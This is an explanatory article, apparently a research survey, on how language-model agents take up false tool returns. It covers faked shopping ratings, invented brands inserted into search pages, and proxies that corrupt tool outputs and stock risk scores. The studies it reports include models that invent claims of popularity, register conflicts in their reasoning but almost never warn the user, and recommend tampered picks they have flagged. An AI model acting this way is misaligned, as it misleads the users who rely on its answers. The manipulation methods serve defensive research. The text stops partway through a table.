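The identical listings probably exaggerate the rating's effect, since a shopper in a real shop has other things to compare. In an earlier test, reported in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, Manić showed three Claude models the same 20 real listings from a search for "coffee beans", 50 times each. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50 because of its expected broad appeal. So the review count seems to matter more with real products than it did in the Christmas test, at least for some models, though a model's other preferences can outweigh it.

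### Invented brands in search results

Another problem is that Rushbeck and the other shops listed with it could not have appeared in any model's training data, whereas many names in real marketplaces do. Luo and Chen measured, among other things, whether a model's familiarity with such names protects buyers. They used FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments), a test of assistants that search the web before recommending something.

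The researchers chose 225 real products in 15 categories, ran a web search for each and saved the first ten suitable pages. Then they edited copies of the pages, replacing the most prominent real brand with an invented one. They kept the rest of each page the same, including its address and its place in the results. They gave the pages to twelve models and counted how often the invented brand appeared in the recommendations. It never appeared in 275 trials with unaltered pages.

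With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 1,154 of 2,700 answers, or 43%. The rates ranged from 13% for Gemini 3 Flash to 74% for the most vulnerable model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than Gemini 3 Flash, recommended the invented brand about three times as often. When an invented brand appeared in an answer, it was the first recommendation in 57% of cases and among the first three in 84%.

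Familiar brands made the models harder to fool. The average rate was 23% for phones and computers, where a few well-known companies dominate, and 82% for restaurants. It was 30% for home appliances, the category closest to the air fryer. The No Hacks test used only invented brands, which probably made the models easier to fool than they would be in a shop full of household names. But familiar brands give only partial protection, and it is weakest for small or local businesses, where people rely most on reviews.

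A single altered page fooled the models 2% to 27% of the time, depending on the model, when it was the first result. In the six models with downloadable weights, it worked only 1% to 4% of the time when it was placed anywhere from second to tenth. The first result is often a page that almost anyone can write.

The models also made up evidence. Answers that recommended an invented brand referred to popularity or other people's approval 1.5 to 11 times as often as other answers did, and some described community discussions that appeared on none of the altered pages. A user might therefore read that an air fryer is a favourite among home cooks when nobody, including its seller, has claimed this.

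Most of the experiment was in Chinese. In an English version with three categories, eight of the twelve models stayed within ten percentage points of their Chinese rates, so language doesn't seem to explain the results.

### Models without their apps

Manić ran the models directly through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many companies' models. Most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude through an app, whose developer may add checks on sellers or require approval before a purchase. Both the original account and *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* point out that the 37% therefore does not estimate how often consumers' agents buy fake deals.

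Finished products have failed similar tests, though. According to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart site and sent Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet completed the purchase in some attempts but not others. Guardio sells consumer security software, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. When iTnews tried ordinary purchases with Comet, the browser filled the cart but wouldn't enter payment details or check out. Leaving checkout to the shopper gives them a chance to stop the order. It doesn't help them see that the rating is false, because the agent has already chosen the product and its page may show the same figures that misled the agent.

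## Why models adopt what a tool returns

When a shopping agent buys an air fryer because of a false 4.9 rating, it has usually seen no other evidence for that rating. It might accept the rating for several reasons. Developers train models to base their answers on the text they receive. The model often has no knowledge of its own about the rating, and the record doesn't show where it came from. The model also requested the rating itself, which may give it more weight than the same rating in a user's message.

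Researchers can test each explanation. If ignorance is the cause, models should reject false values on subjects they know well. If the missing origin is the cause, a label that names the source should greatly change how often models accept false values. If models place special trust in tools, they should accept the same false value less often when a user types it.

### False returns from three tools

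Yang, Song and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). They gave 14 models three tools, took a correct return from each and changed only the part that mattered to the answer.

The models used web search to answer 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how quickly their answers change. Another model rewrote the search results to fit a false answer naturally into the text. The false answers had three levels of plausibility. A model looking up the German chancellor might find Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, or "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name, or "11", the correct answer to a different question.

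In the sub-agent tests, a second language model summarised documents on request, and the team either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim to an accurate summary. In the code-executor tests, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems by writing programs for the tool to run. The team multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to 2, or by a factor of 2 to 101 in a harsher version, and reversed the sign half the time.

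The adoption rate is the share of runs with false content in which the model uses that content in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If an assistant receives false answers to 100 questions and repeats 68 of them, its adoption rate is 68%. If it can answer 50 of those questions from memory and repeats the false answer to 28 of them, its override rate is 56%. These two rates are almost exactly the averages for plausible errors in web search.

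| Tool | What the team changed | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Numbers off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
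| Code executor | Numbers off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The models were fairly good at rejecting an answer of the wrong kind, such as a number where the question asks for a person, but much worse at rejecting a false answer of the right kind, even an invented name. Arithmetic shows the same pattern. Among the smaller errors, the models adopted 56% of false results with the correct sign but only 15% of those with the sign reversed. A false rating of 4.9 is also the right kind of value for its field, so models may accept it too.

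No model was good at resisting errors from every tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the fewest plausible search errors, at 41%, and GPT-5.4-nano adopted the most, at 83%. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 5% of the slightly wrong calculations but 68% of the plausible search errors. Extra reasoning helped somewhat. The larger of two Qwen models adopted 76% of plausible search errors when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first.

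Harder tasks didn't make the models more careful. In one task, the models had to answer multiple-choice questions about a long document that only the sub-agent had read, and they adopted the false answer 95% of the time. The override rate was 92%, but this probably overstates how much knowledge the models gave up. The questions had four options and the models averaged 40% accuracy without the report, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. In another task, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% when both tools were right and 20% to 26% when both were wrong.

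*When Tools Lie* (2026), a smaller experiment with Claude models, supports the same conclusion. Plausible errors in tool feedback cut accuracy on maths problems from 100% to 72% for Haiku and 82% for Sonnet, although each model had fewer than 30 trials with false feedback.

### Questions the model can already answer

Models are more likely to adopt a false value when they haven't learned the correct one in training. In Yang and colleagues' search test, models adopted plausible errors 60% of the time for facts that never change, 66% for those that change slowly and 77% for those that change quickly. With the sub-agent, the rate was 24% for well-known papers that the models could have seen in training and 55% for papers published later. Product prices and review counts also change quickly, so the higher rates are the better guide to data feeds.

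But missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the override rate in search was above 50% for all three groups of facts. All 14 models can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several still answered "Albert II", the name of a monkey, after the search results gave that answer.

A model that answers correctly two times out of three may not be very confident in its answer, which could account for some of these cases. That explanation is less convincing for arithmetic, where four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, yet adopted slightly wrong tool results on about half of the problems they could solve. A better explanation there is that a working code executor is more reliable than a language model at arithmetic, so the executor is normally right when the two disagree.

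Stronger models did better, but not by enough to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues put 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The adoption rates for plausible errors were 52%, 59%, 49% and 49%, respectively, and the override rates were 37%, 33%, 40% and 35%. Each model answered each question only once, so the differences between the four mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

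Researchers studied this kind of conflict before tool-using agents became common. Wu, Wu and Zou's *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models followed an incorrect passage in the prompt when their own answer was right. It examined how this rate varied with the size of the error and the model's confidence in its own answer, and tried to correct the mistakes using the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Those models received the passage in the prompt, whereas an agent chooses the tool, writes the query and can search again if the answer looks odd, so it might be harder to mislead.

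Agents seem to resist wrong tool results better when they can see the evidence themselves. An agent answering questions about an image can compare a tool's output with the image, while a shopping agent has only the record. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. When the agent had the right answer before a tool call and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 14%. That figure is rough because another model judged whether the tool was right, and two runs of that judging disagreed in at least one respect on 35% of the cases.

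### The same value from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether models trust tools more than other sources. They gave six models the same kinds of plausible errors in three ways: as a tool return, as information from the user, and as background text under the heading "Context". The table shows the adoption rates.

| Task | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
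| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

In arithmetic, a model given a wrong result by a user nearly always works out the right one, but it accepts a wrong result from its own program two times in five. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the result's source, because only the tool condition gave the model a code executor, and its prompt told the model to use it. A model that has delegated a calculation may not repeat it, in which case accepting the result would reflect delegation as much as trust.

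For facts and summaries, who supplied the text made little difference. The models believed false search results slightly more often when these came as background text. A star rating is a fact that the model has to look up and can't recalculate, so it probably belongs with the search results. If so, an assistant would be about as likely to believe the air fryer's 4.9 rating if the user pasted it into the chat as if a tool returned it.

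The status of a tool return matters more than the channel. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi (2026) tested models on 1,024 items in which the data from a tool was missing, cut off, out of date or otherwise unusable. Sethi defines an answer as dishonest if it states a value that the data couldn't support or invents an excuse for not answering. The models never gave a dishonest answer when the tool returned the status "error", but up to 45% of answers were dishonest when the status was "ok".

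Sethi measured how often models invented answers rather than how often they adopted a false value, and a careful reader could have spotted the faults. But the result suggests that models treat "ok" as a statement about the data, when it means only that the call went through. In Sethi's test, adding one sentence that made the model state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. This is unlikely to help in the air fryer case, because the retrieval did succeed.

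### Plain statements persuade best

The wording of false text also affects whether models accept it. Zhan and colleagues tested this with POTEMKIN, software they built to rewrite tool responses. Five models searched for evidence on 150 claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed, then judged whether each claim was true. POTEMKIN put false passages into one, three or five of every ten search results. The drift rate was the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the model declined to give one.

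With no false passages, 8% of verdicts were wrong. The drift rate was 40% with one false passage in ten, 56% with three and 58% with five. Most of the effect came from the first false passage, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of the results. One false passage had a much stronger effect here than Luo and Chen found when they altered one page in ten, perhaps because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, while their test required the model to pick out and recommend an invented brand.

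Zhan and colleagues found a drift rate of 55% for plain text in the style of a news agency, 42% for formal text full of citations and statistics, which they had expected to be the most persuasive, and 37% for informal, vague text. They suggest that training has made models less likely to accept writing that tries hard to persuade, but not less likely to accept neutral statements of fact. That would also fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that restaurants' boasts had little effect on stronger models. Product records are written as neutral statements of fact, so this training may not protect against manipulated ones.

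Models also seem to trust true claims less when they are worded cautiously. In a further test, Zhan and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that made the same claim, one in cautious language ("results suggest") and one in confident language ("results prove"). The models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the cautious version and 6.8% in the confident one. For false claims, the wording made little difference, with error rates of 43% and 46%. If the same holds for shopping, a feed that honestly marks a rating as an estimate could lose sales to one that states it as fact. However, the percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model, so the gap amounts to roughly five extra mistakes across all five models.

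The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test in which five of ten passages are false on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average drift rate fell from 58% to 42.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 26%. They didn't repeat the tests of wording, so the results don't show whether current models are still more likely to accept passages in a news-agency style and less likely to accept cautious ones.

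### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Some models adopt a false value after noting that it looks wrong, as several did in the No Hacks shopping test. Yang and colleagues measured this by reading the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers. The clearest case is Qwen3-30B-Think, which makes its full reasoning available. It adopted a slightly wrong calculation 355 times and never warned the user. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259.

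The larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict in 96% of such runs but warned the user in 7%. In web search, where the models had less chance of working out the truth, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the runs in which they adopted the false answer. They warned the user once in 1,401 runs. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in 4% to 15% of runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which could omit doubts. The counts for all models may be a little high because they include remarks about rounding and formatting.

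Across web search and code execution, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning that something might be wrong. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, the figure is 1.5%. That model gave a warning in 53% of the search answers in which it adopted a false value, so a language model can warn the user even when it repeats false content. It is unclear why Muse behaves differently.

The models' internal activations, the numbers they compute as they process text, give further evidence that they register errors they don't report. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell true calculations from false ones, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the result. AUROC, the standard score for such classifiers, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes scored 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000 on the three models tested.

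These scores show that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it or represents the result as false, since a probe can pick up any regular difference between the two groups of activations. To test whether the difference affects behaviour, Yang and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. The pattern they added was the average difference between activations after false returns and after true ones.

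For Qwen3-30B, a small push in the "false" direction lowered the adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with true returns stayed at 100%. An equal push in the opposite direction raised adoption to 86%, which suggests that the signal has some influence on whether this model adopts what its tool returns. A push four times as strong in the "false" direction cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with true returns fell from 100% to 10%.

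The small push had less effect on the other two models, lowering GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 46% to 42% and Gemma-4-31B's from 28% to 25%. Gemma's rate of correct answers when the tool returned false data also fell, from 17% to 7%, so it gave other wrong answers more often.

All of the probing and steering experiments used arithmetic, where a model can at least estimate the right answer. A model has no such way to check a plausible rating like 4.9, so a probe that detects incorrect sums with near-perfect accuracy could fail completely on false ratings.

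### Labels for source and reliability

If models accept false values because the text doesn't show where it came from, adding its origin should help. Yang and colleagues attached a label to every false search result and told six models to consider the label. Some labels named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source. Others rated the result's reliability as high, low, 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95.

Without labels, models adopted plausible errors 75.4% of the time on average. With a source label, the rate was about 71% to 72%, and it was nearly the same for Reuters (72.2%) and Reddit (72.0%). The rate was 70.3% with a "low" reliability label and 74.9% with a "high" one. When models were not instructed to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect on average.

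So a lack of source information explains little of this behaviour, at least when that information is a one-word label. Even when a result was labelled unreliable, the models repeated its false answer 70% of the time. This may be partly because the software had removed the correct answer from the results, which left the models no competing answer to choose. A "low" label might have more effect in a list where another product is labelled "high". The team labelled only false results, so it is also unknown how many correct answers a model would lose if a supplier wrongly marked good data as unreliable.

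### Training to rely on supplied text

Retrieval makes models less prone to inventing facts only if they rely on the retrieved text. The same reliance exposes them to other people's inventions, a problem Zhan and colleagues call a "Grounding Paradox." They add that training tends to discourage models from challenging information they are given, much as it can teach them to agree with users. This explanation is reasonable, but they argue for it without testing it experimentally. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether developers trained them to rely on supplied text.

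Yang and colleagues approached the question from the other end and tried to train the habit out of three models. They used several standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good examples. When all the examples had correct search results, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate rose by 12 points and its accuracy with correct results fell by 11. Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate fell by 6 points, but so did its accuracy, by 7.
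- Adding examples in which a model resisted a false result didn't reliably help. Adoption fell by about 5 points for Qwen3-30B but rose by 10 for GPT-OSS-20B and 4 for Gemma. All three lost accuracy.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the one that resists. It lowered adoption in all three models, by 1 to 5 points, and cost up to 2 points of accuracy.
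- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards correct answers, whether the search results are true or false. It barely affected accuracy, and adoption fell only for Qwen, by 2.5 points.

GPT-OSS-20B's result fits the idea that training on correct tool returns teaches a model to trust tools. But the other two models didn't become more trusting, and the examples came from a Qwen model, so imitating them may simply have made GPT-OSS-20B worse. The training was also tiny by industry standards, with 258 examples in the larger of the two fine-tuning sets and 327 pairs for DPO. It shows that a small amount of standard training doesn't fix the problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google could achieve by making resistance to false data a goal throughout training.

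### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both documents discuss tool outputs. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks sources by authority. It puts tool messages in the lowest category, "No Authority", so a model should ignore a command in a web page unless the user or developer has told it to follow the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. The ranking doesn't settle whether a model should believe a factual claim in a tool's output, such as a rating of 4.9.

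The same version tells models to consider, when calling a tool, whether the tool and whoever is at the other end of it are trustworthy. Its example is a web page that asks for a user's social security number, so the concern is with the data a model sends rather than the data it receives. A later revision came closer to the problem of false data. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

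According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information rather than commands, and judge whether the content is reliable. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of poor or unreliable websites.

That advice is sensible but hard to apply to a data feed. A large marketplace's search tool is well established and works as intended, but the figures it returns may come from a seller nobody has checked. The advice to trust good tools then conflicts with the advice to doubt bad sources, and the record doesn't show which applies. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also adopted about half of the false search results in Yang and colleagues' test, so Anthropic's stated aim has had limited effect so far, at least when the false answer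 is plausible.

### The cost of distrust

The main argument for trusting tools is that they are usually right. The six models that Yang and colleagues used to test remedies answered an average of 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94% with accurate search results. Even if the models got every question wrong when the results were false, they would still do better by searching than by relying on memory as long as at least 56% of results were true. Adopting what a tool returns is therefore a good policy for most tools, but attackers exploit the exceptions.

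A remedy therefore has to be judged by its effect on true returns as well as false ones. Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. Under "Compare", the model had to check the return against its own knowledge and the task's requirements. Under "Verify", it had to use the tool again, in a different way, if the return conflicted with its knowledge. Under "Disclose", it had to report any conflict and explain its choice. The table gives the models' accuracy when returns were true and their adoption rate when returns were plausible but false.

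| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

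The "compare" instruction reduced adoption of false answers most in web search, but it also made the models reject good information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with true search results fell the most, from 91% to 72%. It also received the false answer on only about half of the questions, down from 90%, probably because it answered many of them from memory without searching. On questions where the models saw the false answer both with and without the instruction, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points. It also lost 3.3 points of correct answers when search results were true. If losing a correct answer is as bad as adopting a false one, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 38% of search results are false.

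The "verify" instruction offered a better tradeoff, since it lowered adoption with almost no loss of accuracy. Its benefit in search was small, 4 points on the same questions, but the software also altered the follow-up results, so a second search returned the same false answer. Second searches might help more when the other sources are accurate. The instruction would rarely apply to the air fryer, because it covers only returns that conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

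Zhan and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance on clean data. An instruction to scrutinise tool outputs cut the success rate of false search results from 41% to 14%, but it also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with clean data from 83% to 54%. A filter that removed unusually worded text did worse on both measures, with 22% of attacks succeeding and 48% of clean tasks completed. By the same reasoning, the instruction would do more good than harm only if more than half of the data were false.

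## Why asking the model to check its own data often fails

If the marketplace's database holds an inflated rating of 4.9, an agent that doubts the rating and looks it up again will get the same figure, and may grow more confident in a false number. Checking again generally helps only if it brings in evidence that the original fault didn't affect. In Yang and colleagues' test of the "verify" instruction, the follow-up searches brought in no such evidence.

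How much an agent learns by asking again depends on how persistent the fault is. Suppose that 10% of records are false, that true records always come back the same, and that a false record comes back unchanged with probability s. If the second answer matches the first, the probability that the record is false is

0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9)

For a passing glitch with s = 0.1, the probability that the number is false falls from 10% to about 1%, so asking again was a good test. If someone typed the false number into the feed, s is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, so the agent has learned nothing by asking again.

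Checking a value is also different from recovering from a fault, and agents often do one without the other. An agent checks a value when it obtains fresh evidence about it, and recovers when it reaches the right answer despite the fault.

### False returns from correct tables

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduced ToxicBench, a test that measures the two separately. An agent answers questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, by calling tools that run code or look up rows. A proxy, a program between the tool and the agent, lets the tool run normally and then changes what it returns. If the true answer is Store B with $450,000, the agent might receive Store A with $450,000. The table itself stays correct, so an agent that goes back to the rows can find the right store.

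Some of the alterations multiply a total or swap two places in a ranking. Others attach a correct number to the wrong label, switch the treatment and control groups, or supply an outdated description of a column. Asking the model whether the number looks reasonable won't expose a wrong label, because the number is right.

Tao and Yin gave 118 tasks to a GPT model in three agent frameworks, which are software libraries that manage a model's tool calls. The last column of the table shows how often an agent that received a false value adopted it without checking it or remarking on a problem.

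| Framework | Success with true returns | Success with altered returns | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The drop would probably have been larger if every agent had received a false value, but 14% to 26% never made a call that the proxy could alter. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, average success fell from 99% for both models to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

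### A second attempt without any instruction to verify

Tao and Yin then compared four procedures on the same 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph:

- Base answers the question once.
- Double-pass answers it twice, without showing the second attempt the first answer, and keeps the second answer.
- Verification-only gives the second attempt the first answer as an untrusted claim and asks it to check the source data.
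- Generic Guard does the same and adds a checklist to both attempts, covering matters such as units, denominators and labels.

| Procedure | Success with altered returns | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89% | 16.9 s |
| Double-pass | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Verification-only | 90% | 33.6 s |
| Generic Guard | 97% | 39.8 s |

Double-pass did best even though its prompt never mentions checking, probably because the proxy altered only one return per task. Every later call gave a true result, so the second attempt usually worked from clean data regardless of its prompt. The Base agent could also have made another call, but on numerical tasks, which accounted for 11 of its 13 failures, it sought new evidence in only 3% of the runs in which it had received a false value.

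The 90% for Verification-only probably understates its performance. It scored only about 92% even when the proxy changed nothing, and the automatic scorer seems to have marked some of its correct answers wrong. On 20 tasks that two people also graded, its success rate with altered returns rose from 80% under the automatic scorer to 100% under human grading, the same as Double-pass. The experiment therefore shows no clear benefit from asking an agent to verify beyond that of a second attempt, though it doesn't show that asking makes the agent worse. Verification and a second attempt each roughly double the waiting time.

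This comparison also doesn't prove that clean data explains the whole gain. In a follow-up with 16 tasks, the proxy could alter one return in each attempt instead of one in total. Double-pass went from 16 correct answers to 15 and Generic Guard went from 16 to 13, but these differences are small enough to be chance. The agents could still get true returns later in the same attempt.

### Recovery with clean and corrupted evidence

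In a more controlled experiment, an agent answered 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, each asking for a figure such as a mean or a count. The prompt warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate, but when the tool returned a number about 25% too high or too low, the agent repeated it in all 24 cases.

The agent then made a second attempt, either starting over or reviewing its earlier work. It received a new return for the same quantity, again either true or false. Tao and Yin ran each combination twice per question.

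| Second stage | True return | False return again |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Reviewing earlier work | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The agent readily corrected a wrong answer once it received the right number. With true data, it failed only once, when it used up its request limit paging through raw values. It made almost no difference whether the agent started over or reviewed its work.

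When given false data, the agent could still have found the true value, because the proxy corrupted only the requested quantity and left the raw rows correct. For example, the agent could have checked a false mean by dividing the true total by the true count. It never did so in these 96 runs, though it did make other queries in ten of the 48 reviews where the new return was true. Perhaps an agent investigates when two returns disagree but sees little reason to look further when they match, as when an assistant gets the same 4.9 twice.

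One correct copy of a value was often enough for the agent to answer correctly. When the proxy altered the number but left two correct text versions of it in the same return, the agent answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly at the first attempt. The air fryer's record has only one copy of its rating, so altering it leaves no correct copy in the record to check against.

In another set of runs, the proxy could corrupt checks as well as first returns, with a probability between 25% and 100%. Tao and Yin found that in 101 of 1,572 runs of the three two-attempt procedures, the agent obtained fresh evidence and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, the proxy corrupted every relevant check. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but an automatic search found the correct answer in the evidence for only one of them. Most of these agents therefore seem to have checked the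 data without receiving the correct answer.

When the proxy altered every return it could, no agent adopted a false answer without checking first. Yet between 3% and 38% of the runs with false returns ended in the false answer, depending on the procedure and the type of task. A developer who monitored only whether the agents had checked would have missed these failures.

Tao and Yin distinguish between a new observation, a new route to the data and a new source. Their agents could make new observations and take new routes, but none of the 133 tasks in the original set offered a second source. Going back to the table works in ToxicBench because the table is correct. If the marketplace's own database contains the false rating, the assistant needs a source that doesn't share the error.

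### Stock advice from false risk scores

In *Sell Me This Stock*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose data was false throughout a conversation. They replayed 23-turn financial advice sessions with eight language models. At each turn, the agent looked up market data and news for ten stocks, including Tesla and Procter & Gamble, and recommended three to five of them. The data included a risk score for each stock, from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative).

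Each session ran once with clean data and once with manipulated data, which included inverted risk scores and slanted headlines. With the manipulated data, the agents recommended at least one stock too risky for the user's stated tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns, depending on the model.

The manipulation accounts for only part of that. *AgentDrift*, an earlier version of the paper with seven models, reports rates of 46% to 78% with clean data. The list had only ten stocks, one unsuitable stock was enough to count against a turn, and the users' stated tolerance didn't always match the choices they made. But the manipulation made the mismatches more severe for every model in that version.

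The agents accepted most of the false scores. Of the risk scores they cited, 80% repeated the manipulated value exactly. Manipulating only the current turn's data produced 95% of the violations, so errors building up in the agent's memory were not the main cause. Starting a new conversation would not have helped much.

Wu and colleagues asked the model to verify its own advice, but this failed because the check used the same manipulated data. If the feed gives Tesla a risk score of 1, an agent that asks itself whether Tesla suits a cautious investor will read that score and conclude that it does. The agent can therefore approve the wrong stock even when its reasoning is careful and logically sound.

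*Sell Me This Stock* also tested comparing the data with the model's parametric knowledge. This check uses evidence that the manipulation hadn't touched, since the stocks are famous and a model can know from training that Tesla is volatile. On one of the most advanced models, the comparison flagged contamination in 99% to 100% of turns. But the paper reports that "the agent identifies the tampering and recommends it anyway", and the advice was no more suitable overall.

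Clean evidence is therefore not always enough. In Tao and Yin's controlled experiment, it was a new number the agent could use in place of the old one. A warning that the data is contaminated doesn't supply the correct risk score or remove the stock from the list, so the false score may still be the easiest number to use. This explanation is a guess, but other results fit it. Claude Sonnet noticed the inverted scores unprompted in about five of 230 turns and followed them anyway. In the No Hacks shopping test, the models often bought deals they had called suspicious.

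*Sell Me This Stock* attributes the failure to the agent's decision-making, which stays tied to the tool data even after a warning. Changing the model's internal activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. The paper recommends checking suitability against a data source the agent can't influence.

### When later calls are honest

The results in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* look much more encouraging. The researchers started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

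In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the correct answer. Depending on the alteration, GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 71% to 78% of the time.

The main difference from the stock experiment is that only one search returned false data. The next search could supply the missing fact or contradict the false one, while the stock agents received manipulated data at every turn. The researchers also used only questions that the HotpotQA agents had already answered correctly. The questions were about Wikipedia facts, some of which the models probably knew from training. A false rating in a marketplace's database is closer to the stock case, because every call returns it.

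In 54.8% of the judged runs, or nearly two-thirds of the recoveries, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. The user gets a correct answer in these cases, but nobody learns that the tool needs fixing. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually missed false evidence written in fluent prose.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models ran 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks such as booking travel, with at most one fault in each. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials, so they probably didn't detect the actual fault in all of the 58.8%. A prompt line telling the models to check each result didn't change detection.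 Noticing a fault and recovering from it were also largely separate.

Even so, the wrong values did little visible damage. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run about as often. The agents could recover easily because the false value didn't change the underlying system and later calls returned correct data. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than otherwise similar models without reasoning, but they changed their plans 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often.

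Even a fresh lookup of untampered data can do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent doing simulated household tasks that sometimes received an outdated or missing description of its surroundings. They ran each task twice from the same point, once letting the agent look at its surroundings again and once not. Looking again sometimes turned a failure into a success and sometimes a success into a failure. The team then trained a program to predict when looking again was worth the risk. It raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, nine more successes in 300 runs, and never interrupted a run in which the agent's information was correct.

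Xiao and colleagues also found that the new observation alone doesn't explain the benefit of looking again. Part of the benefit may come from interrupting the agent, so a check that brings no new evidence may sometimes help.

### Verifiers that read the same words

A developer could instead give the check to a second model, perhaps from another company. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested whether such a verifier catches errors caused by the wording of a tool's output. The study used an AI research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute's archive of 17,807 historical documents. The archive held 4,772 documents matching the year 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20. Its formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model, wrote "Found 20 document(s)". The output of another formatter indicated that the tool had searched the full text, when it had read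 only the first million characters.

Nobody was attacking the system, and the tools worked as programmed. Jeffries wrote both misleading and clear descriptions of the same results and gave them to three models in a total of 1,200 runs. The table covers the 960 runs used for the main results and shows how often the models made claims that the evidence didn't support.

| What the misleading text left out | Misleading text | Clear text |
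|---|---|---|
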